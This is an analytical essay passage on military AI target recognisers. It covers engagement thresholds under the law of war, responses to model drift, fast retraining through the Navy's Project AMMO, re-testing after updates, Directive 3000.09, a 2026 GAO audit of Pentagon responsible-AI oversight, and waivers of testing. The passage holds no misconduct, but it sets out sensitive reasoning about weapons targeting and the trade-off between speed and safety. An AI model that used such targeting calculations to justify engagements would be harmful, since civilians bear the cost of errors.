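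Air defence is harder because either mistake can kill friendly forces, and because the right threshold for a crew changes during the day as aircraft come and go.

### A legal duty and a price

One objection to this calculation is that it weighs harm to civilians against missed targets, when protecting civilians is a legal duty. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that the United States has signed but not ratified, requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. If they doubt whether a school is in military use, they must presume that it is not. Deliberately attacking civilians is unlawful whatever the military gain, yet the formula would permit almost any engagement if C_miss were large enough.

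Any threshold below certainty allows some wrong engagements, even if nobody writes down how much worse a false engagement is than a miss. A commander who requires 90% confidence to approve a strike behaves as if a false engagement were nine times as bad as a miss. A 99% requirement implies that it is 99 times as bad. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), allows a trade-off of this kind. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while meeting mission objectives, and adds that this does not mean never engaging targets.

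The reply shows that commanders can't avoid a trade-off, but not that a favourable calculation makes an attack lawful. The law can rule out some attacks before anyone weighs the consequences, and the formula can then help to set the threshold for the rest. The duty to verify also means that the attacker must take a second look if one is feasible, even when the score is so high that the look isn't worth the time under the formula.

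### Five responses

Besides investigating the alert, a commander can raise the recogniser's confidence threshold, forbid its use in some conditions, add human checks, withdraw it or have it retrained. The first four can start immediately. To compare them, suppose a recogniser has reported 1,000 objects, and is right in 776 of 800 reports on open ground and 120 of 200 in snow. A false engagement again carries a penalty of 20 and a miss a penalty of 1. The table counts only targets that the recogniser reported.

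| Response | Right reports acted on | Wrong reports acted on | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 896 | 104 | 2,080 |
| Higher threshold, errors mostly have low scores | 700 | 10 | 396 |
| Higher threshold, errors have high scores | 600 | 70 | 1,696 |
| No use in snow | 776 | 24 | 600 |
| Reviewer who rejects 75% of wrong reports and 12.5% of right ones | 784 | 26 | 632 |
| Reviewer who rejects 25% of wrong reports and no right ones | 896 | 78 | 1,560 |
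| Withdrawal | 0 | 0 | 896 |

*Raising the threshold* is the easiest change to make, and it can be the best response or nearly the worst. It makes the recogniser miss some real targets, and it works only if wrong reports have lower scores than right ones. If they don't, the unit acts on fewer reports, but about one in ten is still wrong. The Air Force's overconfident recogniser would probably have gained little from a higher threshold. The unit needs checked reports to find out whether its wrong reports have lower scores.

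*Narrowing the permitted conditions* keeps most of the benefit in this example because the errors are concentrated in snow, which is easy to see. Software can enforce a limit on depression angle, but a ban on unfamiliar ground is harder to enforce. The unit also loses the recogniser wherever the ban applies, and an opponent who learns of the ban can move there. A ban can't work against good decoys, because nobody knows which reports it should cover.

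*Adding human checks* takes time, about 33 hours for 1,000 reports at two minutes each. The two reviewers in the table differ mainly in how readily they defer to the recogniser, and the more deferential one helps so little that withdrawing the recogniser would be better. Automation bias makes deferential reviewers common, so a commander should check how often reviewers reject reports that testers know to be wrong. Human checks also can't help when a mine detector has started to miss mines, because reviewers see only what it reports.

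*Withdrawal* ends wrong engagements based on the recogniser, but the unit misses every target that only the recogniser would have found. In this example, withdrawal does less harm than carrying on unchanged. It would do far more harm in the defence of a base, where each miss might be a drone that gets through. Withdrawal also fails if the staff who did the work before the recogniser arrived have left or lost practice. In a partial withdrawal, the unit keeps the recogniser running but does not act on its output, so testers can keep comparing its answers with labels and tell when it has recovered.

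These four responses limit the harm but don't repair the recogniser. *Retraining* can repair it if the cause is a change in the images. If only the base rate has changed, rescaling the probabilities may be enough, and if a sensor is faulty, repairing it is usually better than retraining the recogniser to handle the faulty images. Retraining requires labels and time, and it fails when the new labels cover too few of the conditions or when the opponent changes tactics before the new version is ready. The unit still needs one of the other four responses during retraining.

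### Project AMMO and faster updates

The US Navy has tried to shorten that wait for its mine-hunting recognisers through Project AMMO, which reportedly cut the time for an update from six months to days. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology for the armed forces, ran the contracts. It describes the aim as software for the whole cycle of monitoring a model in service, getting data off the vehicle that collected them, retraining, and converting the new model to run on particular hardware.

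DIU's public pages on two contractors are less specific about results. Defense Innovation Unit's *Fiddler Labs* credits that company with a method for detecting drift in data such as images, and with speeding up retraining "significantly". It also reports a successful demonstration in secure government cloud systems. Defense Innovation Unit's *Arize Ai* describes tools that monitor models and group similar images so that developers can find new targets faster. Neither page mentions mines or gives an update time, an accuracy score or a false-alert rate. Both are official and confirm what the Pentagon bought, but they are product catalogue entries that describe each product much as its seller might, so they don't establish how well the products worked.

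Even if the claim of "days" is accurate, it describes how quickly an update arrives, not how well it works. Suppose a survey encounters one mine a day, and a new type of seabed lowers the probability of detection from 0.9 to 0.6. Over a six-month wait for an update, the survey would miss 54 more mines than usual. An update after five days that fully restored performance would reduce this to one or two. But if that update raised the probability of detection only to 0.65, the survey would still miss about 45 extra mines over the six months. Faster updates allow more attempts, but this helps only if testers can tell which ones succeeded.

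An update time measured from when labelled images are ready leaves out the time needed to collect and label them. With synthetic aperture sonar, a day at sea may yield only a few dozen usable images, so collection could take longer than the rest of the update.

### What a small gain can mean

Quick updates would be easier if a few new images were enough. Garcia-Rubio and Heck report a 3% gain from 200 corrected images, which is encouraging given that retraining a single Maven algorithm might take 10,000.

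The abstract gives no starting accuracy, so the size of the gain is unclear. If the detector began at 80%, a 3% gain could mean 83% or, as a proportion of the starting value, 82.4%. The abstract also doesn't specify whether the researchers measured the gain on new images. If they tested the detector on the same 200 images they used to retrain it, it may only have memorised the corrections.

Even a test on 200 fresh images would be too small to confirm a gain of three percentage points, which is only six images. The retrained detector might, for example, correct 14 mistakes and make 8 new ones. If retraining had made no real difference, a split at least that uneven would still occur more than a quarter of the time. The result therefore supports trying small batches of corrections, but it can't show how much accuracy a unit should expect to regain.

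### Why a retrained model is a new model

Retraining changes the weights that produced the old test results, so those results no longer describe the recogniser. A network adjusted to fit new images can lose some of what it learned from the old ones, which is called *catastrophic forgetting*. Suppose a recogniser is right on 95% of images over grass and 60% over snow, and retraining on snow changes these figures to 85% and 90%. A test on snow alone would show a gain of 30 points. But in spring, when nine images in ten show grass, the retrained version would be right on 85.5% of all images, compared with 91.5% for the old version.

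Testers need to score the updated model on images from both old and new conditions, and separately for each vehicle type, because an update that covers only part of the library can worsen recognition of the types it leaves out. None of the test images should come from the flights that supplied the training images, because near-copies would inflate the score. Testers also need to recheck the model's confidence scores. A 96% score from the new weights may correspond to a different probability of being correct than it did before, so the old action threshold may no longer be safe. The monitor needs resetting too, because its reference data describe the old model's behaviour.

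Such tests need many checked reports. With the 95% threshold derived above, the error rate among reports that the unit acts on must stay below about 4.8%. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 62 checked reports if none is wrong. But a recogniser with a true error rate of 3%, which is low enough, would get through 62 reports without an error only 15% of the time. For it to have an 80% chance of passing, the test needs about 800 checked reports, and testers need that many for each condition they want to certify separately. If developers can retrain a model in days, testing may become the slowest part of the cycle.

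### Directive 3000.09

American policy requires both monitoring and re-testing, though not in these quantities. The public text of Directive 3000.09 dates from January 2023. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The deadline fell in early September, so a newer text may replace some of the provisions described here.

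For autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense requires the following in the 2023 version:

- Testers must confirm before service that developers can quickly reprogram the algorithms on new input data.
- After the first operational tests, any further change must undergo appropriate testing to ensure that it has not degraded critical safety features.
- The service that owns the weapon must provide monitoring to identify when a change in the design or the operational environment calls for more tests.

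The last of these applies even if nobody has changed the software, so it covers drift. Some weapons that can select and engage targets without further human intervention face an additional review by three senior officials. Before such a weapon enters service, the officials must verify that it has a monitoring regime to detect changes in the environment, the data inputs and how units use the weapon. A later version needs a new review if its algorithms, targets, environment or expected countermeasures differ substantially from what the officials approved.

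The directive does not specify a minimum accuracy, a maximum detection delay, the number of labels a monitor needs, or how large a difference is "substantial". A developer could argue that retraining on 200 new images is routine maintenance, while a tester could object that it changed every weight. In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review, including the check that a monitoring regime exists. The waiver does not cover the general duties to test and monitor, which are in a different part of the directive.

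Many recognisers fall outside the directive. It excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons, so an unarmed underwater vehicle that hunts mines appears to be exempt. Software that only proposes targets to headquarters planners may also be exempt, even though its errors can lead to a strike.

A weapon's category also determines who checks the monitoring. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026 while the update was pending, gives the example of a drone swarm sent to attack a particular tank formation. Because an operator chose the formation, the weapon appears to count as semi-autonomous, which exempts it from the senior review. If the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives, it is unclear whether the drones may search for them one by one. That search would rely much more on the recogniser, and no senior official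 would have had to verify that anyone was monitoring it.

### Legal reviews and medical devices

Lawyers separately review whether a weapon is consistent with the law of war. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires this review whenever a state develops or acquires a new weapon. The United States conducts such reviews under its own policy, and Directive 3000.09 extends them to modifications of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. For weapons that need the senior review, lawyers give a preliminary opinion before formal development and a full one before the weapon enters service.

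A legal review depends on evidence about how the weapon behaves. If lawyers approved a recogniser because tests showed that it could tell military trucks from buses, a fall in accuracy weakens the basis for their approval, even though nobody has modified anything. The directive requires monitoring that triggers new tests in that situation, but it does not explicitly require a new legal review. A simple remedy would be to send the new test results to the lawyers.

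Armed forces could copy part of the way medical device regulators handle frequent updates. Since the end of 2022, American law has let the Food and Drug Administration approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with a device. The manufacturer describes in advance which changes it intends to make, how it will test each one, what results count as a pass, and what new risks the changes may bring. It can then release any update that stays within the plan without submitting a new application. A change outside the plan, such as use on a new kind of disease, generally needs a new review.

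An equivalent plan for a recogniser might permit retraining on new terrain if the new version passes fixed tests on both old and new terrain, but require a full review before anyone adds a new class of target. This would avoid negotiation after each update while keeping the tests. It would work less well than in medicine, partly because hospitals usually learn what was wrong with a patient. Opponents also study recognisers in order to evade them, and their next countermeasure is hard to cover in a plan.

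### The audit of October 2026

People have to carry out rules of this kind. On 14 October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence*, a report on the Pentagon's programme for responsible AI. GAO counted 378 uses of AI across the department as of February, and target recognition was among those it examined. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had the job of building trust in such systems through testing and monitoring, among other things.

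The division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). Officials told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still incomplete. A council meant to help the services share solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still had no charter defining its duties or how often it should meet.

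The auditors also surveyed officials on ten projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles, though most of the ten had taken at least first steps to follow those principles. The Pentagon agreed with the recommendations to address the staff shortage and define the council's role but had not carried them out by 22 October.

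These figures show weak central support more clearly than they show a lack of monitoring. The department leaves most of the work to the individual services, so others besides the three people in a central division check its models. An official who doesn't know about future monitoring may be working on an early prototype. Ten selected projects are also too few to estimate a share for all 378. Even if the auditors had picked them at random, three in ten would be consistent with a true share from about 7% to 65%. Still, uncertainty at an early stage is concerning, because drift monitoring needs labels, reference images and a budget, which are hard to arrange late in a project.

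### The power to waive tests

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements for testing, contracting and hiring unless they are set by statute. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes the board as part of a drive for speed that also requires the department to adopt leading commercial models within 30 days of their release. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, not statute, so the board may be able to waive its testing rules. Having this power does not mean the board has waived a test for any target recogniser.

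In a January speech quoted by KJZZ, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called approval cycles of months and years unacceptable and argued that moving too slowly is a greater risk to national security than "imperfect alignment". Delay can indeed kill people if a detector that could spot drones like the one that hit Port Shuaiba is awaiting approval, because other bases stay exposed each week.

A memo on defences against drones that Hegseth signed on 28 September applies this reasoning in detail. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders must weigh both the risk of delay and the risk of using a system, and lawyers should finish weapons reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need. Approvers are to give interim or time-limited permission where tests indicate a low or manageable risk. Some details may differ in the corrected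 copy the Pentagon has since issued, which Vincent (2026) reported in November in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

Time-limited permission suits a recogniser because someone must re-examine the evidence before conditions have changed too much. Two other provisions of the memo could cause trouble. The first bars the services from repeating a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a "material change" creates new risk. If officials take that to mean a change to the equipment, a recogniser that has moved from desert to snow would not get a new review, although the experiments on new scenes suggest it should. The second requires approvers to reuse another service's test results for commanders who face the same threat, but the same drone can look quite different to another sensor, or against a city instead of the sea.

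Kane and Chaudhry accept that many of the old barriers deserved to go, but they object that the department has not built the capacity to evaluate what it adopts. They write that the June memorandum made assurance one of its four pillars but assigned no office to provide it and directed no money to it. They also argue that skipping evaluation can defeat the purpose of adopting systems quickly, because operators stop using a system once they learn they can't trust it.

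Their argument is mainly about generative models, which they contrast with older, narrow systems that do one task and stay fixed. But a fixed recogniser's test results also become outdated when its surroundings change, so the traditional approach, which they call "test now, deploy forever", suits it no better than it suits a generative model.

The dispute over whether to field an update quickly or test it first has the same structure as the decision to engage. Suppose that a sound update to an air-defence recogniser would stop two more drones a week, while a faulty one would stop no more drones and cause one attack a week on a friendly aircraft. Suppose also that one such attack is as bad as missing 20 drones. Fielding the update untested is then the better choice only if the probability that it is sound exceeds 20/(20 + 2), or about 91%. The length of the test doesn't affect this threshold,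 because each week of delay forgoes the same benefit and avoids the same risk.

With these numbers, a developer whose last 50 updates all passed their tests has a fair case for fielding the next one early and testing it in service, but a developer who has had one update in five fail does not. Without a record of test results, neither side can show which situation applies, and each waived test means one fewer result in that record.
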